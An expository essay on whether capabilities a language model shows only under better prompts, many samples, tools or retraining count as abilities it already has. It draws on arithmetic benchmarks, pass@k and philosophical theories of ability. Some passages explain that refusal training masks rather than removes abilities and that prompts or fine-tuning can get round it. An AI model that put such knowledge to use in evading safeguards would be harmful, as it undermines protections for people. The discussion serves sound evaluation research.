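# Whether latent capabilities count as possessed capabilities in evaluating AI systems

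## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system's capability at a task is called latent if the system fails the task under ordinary testing but would succeed after a specified change in conditions, procedure or training. Researchers disagree about whether the system already has such a capability before the change, especially in the case of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model may fail a task even though it performs each step correctly in isolation, or fail on the first attempt and succeed on the fortieth. Researchers have no agreed definition of a capability that would settle such cases. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that researchers mostly settle conflicting claims informally.

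Suppose a model adds any two single-digit numbers without error but usually gets the wrong total for two forty-digit numbers. Can it add forty-digit numbers?

Real models have come close to this description. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems, the newest from August 2025, a hundred random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to "Write just the answer." Every model that didn't run code fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at 20 digits. The errors look like slips in ordinary long addition. For Claude Opus 4.1, 87.9 percent of wrong answers were consistent with either shifting one number sideways by a few columns or mishandling a carry in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10.

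Even a small chance of slipping at each borderline column makes a long sum likely to fail. About one column in five is borderline, so a forty-digit sum has around eight of them, and a model with a 10 percent chance of slipping at each would get all eight right only 43 percent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Bie and colleagues found that independent slips of this kind describe the carry errors of several models fairly well, but this may understate how quickly accuracy falls on longer inputs. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of whole answers on addition and other repetitive tasks. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short inputs, then collapsed faster than independent errors would predict.

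A primitive ability is the ability to perform one step that counts as basic for the task, such as adding two digits. A composite ability is the ability to perform a task by carrying out primitive steps in an order fixed by an algorithm. An engineer can usefully say that a model can add two long numbers, meaning that it has all the primitive abilities and lacks only the means of combining them. Some philosophical accounts hold that this is enough in principle. But a bookkeeper who will paste in the numbers and copy out the result should be told that the model can't add them.

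A third answer is "with a written procedure". In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) placed three worked additions before the question, none with an answer longer than five digits, and spelled out every carry. An OpenAI model of the time, with no retraining, then added almost perfectly up to 19 digits, the length at which it began to run out of room for text. They did not test forty-digit additions. This answer is useful because it specifies the condition under which the model succeeds. But it leaves open whether the prompt reveals a capability or creates one, which Anwar and colleagues thought unclear in the similar case of a model that multiplies after a prompt has explained how to do it by additions.

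The three answers need not contradict each other, because each assumes different background conditions, meaning everything held fixed around a model in a test, including the prompt, the tools and the time allowed. The real disagreement is over possessed capability, meaning a capability that can truly be ascribed to the system as it now is, and over which conditions "as it now is" includes. Philosophical analyses of ability are relevant to that disagreement.

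### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a toy example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the token after "The dog chased" has a 66 percent probability of being "cat", 24 percent "ball" and 10 percent "car", so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even; at half the standard value, "cat" is picked nearly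 nine times in ten. Because of sampling, the same model can get a prompt right on one run and fail on another.

Two details of this process matter for long sums. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, counted from the left, so a forty-digit number arrives as thirteen groups and one leftover digit. Bie and colleagues found it more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. Models also write text from left to right, whereas carrying runs from right to left. A model that answers directly must therefore produce the leading digits before it has written any of the columns they may depend on. If it writes out the columns first, each finished step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one, which is a large part of why a written procedure can help.

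### What training does

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly, but it may respond to a question with a list of further questions, since some documents continue that way.

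Everything after this stage is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to predict each next token of the response. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. The reward can reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, come from an automatic check, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic rule-based verifier. Such a check can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so what retraining can achieve depends on what the model already produces when sampled.

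The stages of training are easiest to see in a fully open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family that went through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared saved versions of one small Olmo model on sums of up to six digits. Carries were about as easy to read from the model's internal activity after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning. But whichever version finished the sum, it got more answers right when it continued from the final version's written reasoning. Altering the internal carry information did not reliably change the answers, so it is unclear whether the model was using it.

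### Four ways in which a capability can be latent

The model that fails at forty digits might succeed after a single change, which could be any of four quite different ones.

A model may have the parts of a capability without combining them. For example, it may add digits and handle carries correctly when it does each separately, but not combine these steps to add two forty-digit numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, point out that success on the parts can be misleading, because on a task made of two problems, one run may solve the first and another the second, while no run solves both.

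A model may succeed only rarely, for example by giving the right total in three attempts out of a thousand. Getting that total requires no change to the model or the prompt, but someone has to draw many samples and recognise the right one. Recognising a correct sum takes a calculator, which makes the thousand attempts pointless. But if tests can show whether a computer program is correct, one success in a thousand may be very useful. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, eight models solved both halves of a paired mathematics task in 8.2 percent of cases on average with one run, and in 33.3 percent when any one of up to 128 runs could count.

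What is missing may be a prompt, such as the worked additions of Zhou and colleagues, or a tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in the *AI-rithmetic* tests once it could run code, usually by writing a short program for the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. A scaffold is software around a model that splits tasks, stores results, calls tools or checks answers. Elicitation is changing prompts, tools, sampling or training to get the best performance a model can give. Sometimes the missing prompt only clarifies what the tester wants, without supplying a method. Anwar and colleagues note that a benchmark score does not show whether a model was incapable or did not take up the request.

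Finally, the model may need retraining, which can be slight or extensive. A few examples that teach a model to put its answer in the expected format add very little to what it can do. At the other extreme, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the programming model Codex by training GPT models on a further 100 billion tokens, mostly of code. GPT-3 had solved none of their 164 test problems, and Codex solved 28.8 percent at the first attempt. It would be odd to say that GPT-3 could program to that standard all along. Chen and colleagues also found that starting from a GPT model made training faster but gave no better final result than starting from scratch, which is decent evidence that the ability came from the new data.

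There is no reason to expect the same answer for all of these cases. When a model succeeds only rarely, it does so with its existing weights and prompt, so it is comparatively easy to argue that it possesses the capability, even if very unreliably. Retraining on the scale of Codex produces what is for most purposes a different model. When the right prompt is missing, or the parts of the capability have not been combined, the answer depends largely on how much the added procedure contributes to the success.

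### Measuring rare success: pass@k

The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Codex, p was 0.005 on one of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues print. A single attempt almost always fails, but a hundred attempts include a correct program about 39 percent of the time.

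In practice p is unknown. Testers draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the sets of k that one could pick from the n samples, and the top counts the sets that contain no correct answer. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random set of k has only failures in it, and one minus the fraction is the chance that it has at least one success. (If fewer than k samples are wrong, the top is zero and the estimate is 1.) For a whole benchmark, testers average the estimate over the problems.

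With n = 10 samples, c = 1 correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 sets of five, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the correct answer. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, which is right because the correct answer is equally likely to be among the five picked or the five left out. Putting the observed rate of one in ten into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives an estimate that is too low on average. Ten samples are also very few, since the estimate would be 0.78 with two correct answers and 0 with none.

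A high pass@k depends on being able to tell which answer is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as a model's score when an oracle, in this case a set of tests for each program, picks out its best answer. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample each, and 77.5 percent with a hundred samples and the tests to choose between them. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5 percent.

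### Why the answer matters

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations use them to decide whether it can take over some piece of work. Anwar and colleagues distinguish claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. To judge a system safe, developers and regulators need evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. An office that wants a model to do its arithmetic needs that capability to be robustly present under the conditions in which its staff will use the model, often with one attempt and nobody checking. A latent capability is of little use to that office until someone has made the change needed to elicit it and tested the result.

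A claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability fails if the capability is latent. People who want to misuse a model can rewrite the prompt, sample a thousand times, attach tools, and retrain the model if its weights are public. An evaluator who sees the model fail under one prompt therefore learns little about what these people would get from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

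## What it means to be able to do something

Philosophers have long asked when an unused power counts as an ability. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished three senses in which someone can be called a knower. Any human being is a knower in the sense of belonging to a kind that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, even while thinking about something else. Someone who is currently using grammar, say to identify a letter on the page as an A, is a knower in the strongest sense.

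The untaught person has to learn before using knowledge, whereas people who already have it can use it when they wish. Aristotle compares having knowledge without using it to being asleep. The untaught person's potential is more like that of a boy who we say may become a general. Aristotle points out that we can say the same of a grown man and mean that he is much closer to becoming one.

A capability that appears only after heavy retraining, like the retraining that turned GPT-3 into Codex, resembles a boy's capacity to become a general. Burnyeat (2002) explains in *De Anima II 5* that in ordinary alteration, a thing loses one quality and takes on another from the same range. Retraining literally does this, since it overwrites old weights with new ones. Rewording a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a model that succeeds once someone words the question better is closer to a grammarian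 who is thinking about something else.

The comparison with the grammarian is imperfect. The grammarian can use his knowledge whenever he wishes, but a language model does nothing until somebody gives it text. In this respect its abilities are more like perception, which Aristotle says requires an object as well as a perceiver. Worked examples in a prompt are even harder to classify. They resemble a lesson, but they don't change the model's weights, so any improvement in its addition lasts only for that conversation.

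Ordinary speech uses "can" for both kinds of potential. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) discusses the sentence "John can speak Greek", which may mean that John is fluent or only that he, unlike an ape, could learn. On the first reading, John can normally do something that amounts to speaking Greek, while on the second he can do something now that would make him a Greek speaker. People who disagree about whether a model "can" do something are sometimes just using different readings, and they can settle the matter by saying which they mean. But to settle the cases in between, they need an account of what "can" requires.

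### Possibility and trying

Many philosophers and linguists treat ability as a restricted kind of possibility. On this view, an agent can do something if the agent does it in some possible situation where certain facts are held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of Jane, whose bicycle has been stolen. It is possible for her to ride it if only her body and training are held fixed, but not if the theft is held fixed too. On one popular version of the view, the speaker's context determines which facts to hold fixed, so "Jane can ride her bike" may be true in one conversation and false in another.

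Under this analysis, it is very easy to count as able to do something. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard, announcing that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so it can happen that she hits it, but few people would agree that she is *able* to hit it. Considering only normal situations does not help, because that would also exclude things she is able to do. Susie speaks English, so she is certainly able to say "The world is everything that is the case", but for a small child, saying this opening line of Wittgenstein's is at least as abnormal as hitting a bullseye.

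Anthony Kenny used a pack of cards to raise a related difficulty. Someone drawing from a face-down pack can draw a card that is red or black, but can't draw a red one on request, or a black one on request. If ability only required success in one suitable possible situation, the person would have at least one of these narrower abilities, because any card they drew would be either red or black. Some defenders of the possibility analysis reply that ability requires success across a set of nearby situations, which makes reliability part of the definition.

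A language model that gives the right total three times in a thousand is in much the same position as Susie. It is possible for the model to succeed, and on the least demanding version of the possibility analysis, being able to do something means only that it is possible to succeed at it.

The main rival is the conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume and which G. E. Moore took up in 1912. In its usual modern form, an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. This handles Susie's case better. She would say the sentence if she tried, but nobody can confidently assert that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. The conditional captures the idea that saying "I can" offers a kind of guarantee.

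As a definition, however, it is too strict in some cases. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, it is false that she would have succeeded if she tried, yet she surely had the ability. Trying can also cause failure. A healthy man can breathe normally for five minutes, but may stop doing so if he concentrates on it.

### General abilities, specific abilities and masks

A common response to the golfer example is to distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve, meaning she is in a position to do it there and then. On a train without her racket, she has only the general ability. The golfer had the general ability to sink such putts, but one can say she lacked the specific ability on this occasion.

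The distinction between general and specific abilities also applies to masks, which are conditions that stop a power from showing itself without removing it. Wood burns when heated, for example, but not in a vacuum chamber. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, a person can generally break the vase on their desk by dropping it, but not while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. The person still has the general ability to break the vase but lacks the specific ability while the wrapping is on.

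Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, similarly distinguishes global abilities, which require success across a good range of circumstances, from local ones, which specify particular circumstances. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is in the room, so she lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. An agent may also have a local ability without the global one. Whittle imagines someone who fails to jump a five-foot bar in nearly all circumstances but reliably clears it under one exact set of fortunate conditions. A model that succeeds under one peculiar prompt and fails under every ordinary one is like this jumper. Its success is repeatable, but it would be misleading to say without qualification that the model can do the task.

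Mandelkern and colleagues propose that an agent has a general ability if it has the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal situations. Context determines which situations are normal and what proportion is suitable. The proportion can be low, since people say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he misses half the time.

It is harder to say which conditions are "normal". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, describes Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do so only while listening to classical music. It is true to say that each has the ability, but no single set of conditions allows both to exercise it, and there is no community standard for what counts as normal for this task. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions must determine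 the conditions. For example, when a woman asks her brother whether her frail father can walk to the car, they both understand that she means fifty metres on flat ground.

Two models that each need a differently worded prompt are like Mary and Marty. There is no normal prompt for adding forty-digit numbers, so an evaluator who reports that a model can or can't do it has to specify which prompts the claim covers.

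### Agents who cannot try

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis comes from Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer. Suppose someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. He has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because the pieces remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to reach for one. His arm works normally, so he would succeed if he tried to take a piece. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can take one, but he can't, because he is unable to try.

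Mandelkern and colleagues try to repair the analysis by adding a restriction. On their version, an agent can do something if there is a *practically available* action such that the agent would do the thing if it tried that action. The action tried can be different from the thing itself, so the man who breathes abnormally when he concentrates on breathing can breathe normally by trying to write a paper. An action is typically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal. Larry could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so that action is not available to him, and the repaired analysis correctly implies that he cannot take it.

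Availability depends partly on knowledge. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, including the winning one, number seven, but she doesn't know which one wins. In the sense that matters to her, she can't win. A bystander who knows the winning button may still truly say that she can, because she only has to press the seventh. Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading subjective and the second objective. Prompts are similar. An evaluator who has found the one wording in a hundred that works may say that getting the right answer out of the model is easy, but a user who doesn't know the wording is in Lizzie's position. How hard the wording is to find matters a good deal when the capability is dangerous.

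Kittle thinks the repair fails because people can have phobias without knowing it. Suppose Larry doesn't know about his, deliberates calmly and decides to take the candy, but would still be unable to reach for it. The repaired analysis counts taking the candy as available to him, so it wrongly implies that he can take it.

Kittle also argues that the conditional analysis has a more fundamental problem. Its defenders usually adopt a thin notion of trying, as doing whatever one takes to be needed, because thicker notions such as choosing or intending bring in their own counterexamples. But if trying is just acting, then asking whether Larry can try is asking whether he can act, which is what the analysis was meant to explain. Any extra condition that properly answered this question would be a complete account of ability by itself, making the conditional unnecessary. Kearl and Wallace (2024),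 in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, similarly object that such theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They accept this in an account of what "can" means but not in an explanation of what ability is.

Another way to keep the link between ability and trying is to treat an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, as a glass is disposed to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this proposal inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Jaster's later view is that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. This proportion is quite close to a test score that leaves out the cases where the system didn't try.

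It is unclear whether a language model can try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues face the same problem with machines, since people say that an elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds. They suggest that someone else does the trying, so the elevator has this ability if it would carry the weight when a normal operator loaded it and pressed the button. Kittle objects that this doesn't generalise, because an asteroid may be able to cause a mass extinction even though no one could make it do so. The suggestion works better for language models, because they always have a user. But it turns a claim about what the model can do into a claim about what people can do with it. The two can differ, since a novice may be unable to get malware from a model that would produce it for an expert within minutes.

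### A conditional analysis for models

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models. They don't claim to explain ability in general, so Kittle's charge of circularity is less of a problem for their account, as long as testers can tell whether a model is trying without already knowing what it can do.

Testing an ability requires choosing questions and a standard of success. For two-digit addition, a question is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. A prompting strategy turns the question into the model's input, for example by placing the numbers in "What is … + …?", and the same pair can yield many different inputs. The strategy is one of the background conditions, along with the tokenizer (which splits the text into tokens) and the sampling method.

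Harding and Sharadin set out three requirements for testing whether a model is able to do something. An evaluator violates all three by asking one question under one set of background conditions and judging the model able if it answers correctly and unable if it doesn't.

The more reliably a model succeeds at a task, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a good translation, but it would be absurd to credit it with those abilities. This example doesn't settle how reliable a model must be, and for harmful abilities even a single success may be worrying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold to separate real capability from lucky guesses. It counts a task as within a model's stable capability only if the model's probability of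 solving it reaches a set minimum, and as out of reach if that probability is close to zero. Tasks with mixed results fall in a band between the two. A success rate of three in a thousand would fall in that band or below it on any ordinary choice of minimum. A single failure is also weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may miss one item because of ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or a fault in the software that reads its answer, and therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

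**Competence and performance.** Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A definition of ability should likewise allow a model's ability to stay the same while its results vary with the prompt, the sampling method or how the software splits the text into tokens.

**Non-coincidence.** Kevin might label every vase correctly and still be unable to detect forgeries. He might have memorised these vases, or he might be labelling the worn ones as fakes in a collection where that happens to be right. Language models also use memorisation and shortcuts to answer test questions. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough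 words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where these rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

A simple possibility analysis satisfies the first two requirements. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. Harding and Sharadin think this is what most machine learning researchers have in mind. But the analysis doesn't rule out coincidence, so they add a conditional. In their definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the questions: if the model's output is "best explained by its being directed at" the task, then the model succeeds.

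They call the condition about explanation "trying" for brevity, without claiming that models have intentions. The definition therefore combines the two older analyses. Like the possibility analysis, it requires only that suitable conditions exist, but under those conditions attempts must succeed.

### The test for trying, with 23 + 34

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't.

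Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change if the user replaces 23 with 24, but not if the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model that behaves this way counts as trying to add.

Now suppose the user first instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question is. It again answers 57, which is correct. But replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the output was not an attempt at addition. More likely, the model was repeating the number it had been told to give, which the tester can confirm by changing the number in the instruction. Or suppose the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57. Then a change that should be irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign, will probably change the answer.

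A model can attempt a task and fail. If its wrong answer of 56 changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording changes, the model has attempted addition. The carrying and alignment slips that Bie and colleagues found on long sums are good evidence of attempts in this sense.

The complete protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as a question and as a success, and generate many questions.
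2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each of them.
3. Turn every question into an input and run the model on it.
4. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that were not attempts.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, conclude that it has the ability. If there is none, conclude that it lacks it.

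Suppose a tester gives a model 200 two-digit sums. On 60 of them, the model doesn't attempt an answer and instead does something else, such as commenting on the history of arithmetic. It attempts the other 140 and gets 133 right. An ordinary benchmark would record a score of 66.5 percent, but step 5 concerns the success rate among attempts, which is 95 percent. A high success rate would be weak evidence if the model had attempted only six sums, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. Without some minimum, a model that never attempted the task would pass, since none of its attempts would have failed.

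Taken literally, the test for trying works poorly for unreliable models. It requires the same output after an irrelevant change, but a model that makes random slips will often give a different answer just because it ran again. The imaginary model with a 10 percent chance of slipping at each of the eight borderline columns of a forty-digit sum gets 43 percent of such sums right. Suppose a tester asks for each sum twice, in different words. If a slip in a given column always has the same effect, the two answers agree only when the model slips in the same columns both times or doesn't slip at all. The chance of agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at one column and 0.82⁸, or about 20 percent, over all eight. Both answers are correct in 0.9¹⁶ of all cases, or about 18.5 percent. If the tester discards the sums on which the answers disagree, about a fifth remain, and the model is right on 91 percent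 of those, so it looks highly reliable even though it gets most sums wrong.

Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one way of applying the definition, and a tester could avoid this problem by comparing the usual answer over many runs or by examining the errors. They also acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour. They add that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and that it is often unclear how far one must reword a question before memorisation stops being a likely explanation for the answer. They think difficult cases may require looking inside the model.

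By the definition, a model lacks an ability only if no background conditions would bring it out, but the protocol can test only some of those conditions. A positive result is therefore much more reliable than a negative one. A model that reliably succeeds under the fifth prompt has the ability, but a model that fails under fifty prompts might still succeed under another. This is a problem for safety evaluations, which depend on negative results.

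### Hidden abilities, new weights and scaffolds

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability even if a poor prompt conceals it. The prompt is a background condition, and it is enough that a good one exists. They distinguish between getting a model to attempt a task, instead of something else, and helping it succeed. A few solved examples at the start of a prompt may do the first, among other things. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning usually doesn't affect whether it tries, but makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

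They treat refusals in the same way. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly affects how often a model attempts a task, and does not change its chance of success when it tries. Such training alters the weights relatively little, further training easily undoes it, and the right prompt can often get round it. On their view, the training masks the capability without removing it. This is plausible for refusals, but their argument does not extend to all reinforcement learning, some of which aims to make attempts more successful.

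Suppose, though, that refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever lead the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though we would like to say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this is the same problem as Larry and the red candy. They suggest borrowing the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, and measuring how available an action is to a model by the probability that the model produces text that would carry it out. Whether a model can try then has an answer that does not rely on a prior notion of ability, which is more than Kittle thought possible for humans. But probability comes in degrees, and the account sets no threshold for counting an action as available. An attempt that turns up once in a million samples is available to someone who can generate a million samples.

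Harding and Sharadin treat latent capabilities that require retraining differently, because they identify a language model with its architecture and weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a different model. They see no difference in kind between adjusting an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. On their view, the original model does not, strictly, have the abilities that fine-tuning adds, although they accept that if very little fine-tuning is needed, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

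Distinguishing abilities that prompting reveals from abilities that training creates puts a sharp boundary where the practical difference may be slight. Suppose a tester wants a model to write its totals in the required format, and can try either adding a sentence to the prompt or training the model on ten examples. If the prompt works, the model already had the ability, even if training would also work. If only training works, the tester has made a new model that has the ability. Whether the original model had it then depends on whether anyone could have found a prompt with the same effect, which nobody may know.

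Harding and Sharadin count whatever evaluators hold fixed in all evaluations of a model as part of the model, and whatever they vary as a background condition. By this rule, the weights are part of the model, but prompts, sampling methods and tokenizers are not, because researchers vary them, though they vary tokenizers only occasionally. When a scaffold becomes especially complex, such as when software chains together many calls to a language model, Harding and Sharadin regard it as a change to the architecture that creates a new model. An ability that appears only inside such a scaffold belongs to the larger system.

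Here too the boundary is hard to place. A prompt is a background condition even if it contains a complete method for long addition. Whether a short program that only passes the model one column at a time is also a background condition depends on whether it counts as complex, although it may contribute less of the method than the prompt does. The rule also makes what counts as part of the model depend on evaluators' habits. If every evaluator began to use the same standard instructions, those instructions would become part of the model without any change in its weights. Harding and Sharadin accept that their way of drawing the line is largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness.

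### Which background conditions are admissible

Since a single favourable set of conditions is enough, an evaluator could in principle credit a model with almost any capability by choosing the right conditions. The simplest way is to put the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that copies an answer from its prompt is not trying to do the task, so step 4 excludes these outputs.

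Their reply works if the tester chooses the change carefully. Suppose a prompting strategy always adds a hint, so that the input reads "What is 23 + 34? Hint: 57." If the tester changes the question to 24 + 34 and reruns the whole strategy, the hint becomes 58 and the model answers 58, so it appears to be adding. To expose the copying, the tester has to change 23 to 24 and leave the old hint in place. If the model still answers 57, it was repeating the hint. In general, the tester needs a change that would affect the output differently under the two explanations, and finding one requires some idea of what the rival explanation is.

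The rule against copying does not settle how wide a range of honest conditions an evaluator should consider. Harding and Sharadin say this depends on the evaluator's purpose. For a claim about what a model can do in general, any honest conditions will do. For a claim about one deployment, the evaluator should use the kinds of questions users will ask and vary only what users can vary. In an ordinary chat application, that is the wording of the prompt, since the developer controls the rest. A model behind a perfect content filter would keep its general ability to write hate speech, but the product would lack the specific ability to do so in that deployment. A general ability is not always necessary. Kevin, who memorised his vases, could work for an auctioneer who handled only those.

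In these terms, the bookkeeper with the forty-digit sums is asking about a specific ability, while an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities is usually asking about a general one. Comparing two models with a single shared prompt would be unfair if each works best with its own prompt, just as it would be unfair to test Mary and Marty with only heavy metal playing.

A harder case is a prompt that supplies a method but no answers. For example, a prompt might list the sums of all pairs of digits and explain in detail how to carry. Given this prompt, a model adds correctly. Its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording of the question does, so by the test it is trying to add. The test cannot distinguish adding from following written instructions that amount to addition, because with this prompt both produce the same behaviour. The model therefore counts as able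 to add, just as it would if the prompt contained only the question.

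## Complex abilities built from simple ones by an algorithm

A written method for long addition is an algorithm, a finite set of instructions that specifies what to do at each step. Each instruction is easy, and someone who knows the single-digit sums can work out any one column, however long the numbers are. This seems to imply that the person can already, in principle, add numbers of any length. Philosophers have debated a very similar inference since the 1980s, although most were interested in what people mean by the plus sign and only incidentally in what people can calculate.

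### Kripke's sceptic and the sums nobody will do

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke considers a person, call her Jones, who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

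Every answer Jones has given fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic argues that she should now answer 5 if she wants to keep using the word as she did before. Kripke grants that this suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and he asks what that fact could be.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct: it is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever Jones means, and it is the right answer to her question only if she means addition. The sceptic challenges only the second.

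Jones might reply that she learned a procedure. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. Kripke's sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she didn't mean "quount". Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless the heap was made from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

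A more promising reply appeals to Jones's dispositions. She was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile before anything strikes it. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* quotes Kripke's definite version of this view, in which a sign *f* refers to a function φ if the speaker is disposed, when asked for *f*(m, n), to reply with the numeral for φ(m, n). This rules out quus as first defined, because Jones would have said 125, not 5.

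But some numbers are so long that Jones would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. The sceptic can therefore define another function that equals the sum when the numbers are small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. This is called the finitude problem, but Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster* that the name is slightly misleading. The problem would remain even if Jones had infinitely many dispositions involving the plus sign, since they would still cover only a finite part of addition.

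### Warren's composite dispositions

One response is to look at the steps of a calculation instead of its final answer. Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the answer Jones would accept for a huge sum is the one "given by reiterating procedures" she is already disposed to use (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Later writers developed the idea. *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski, 2012) discusses a group of views that ground what people mean in their dispositions to complete simple tasks.

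Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) is more explicit about how the simple tasks combine. According to Guardo, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. Jones has a simple disposition to say 5 when someone asks her for 2 + 3. Few people can add 1,091 and 2,906 immediately, but Jones would reach 3,997 by working through the columns, so she has a complex disposition to give that answer. For numbers so large that she would die before finishing, she has neither of these but does have a composite disposition to give the sum. An agent has a composite disposition to do something if and only if doing it would be the output of certain linked dispositions that the agent has.

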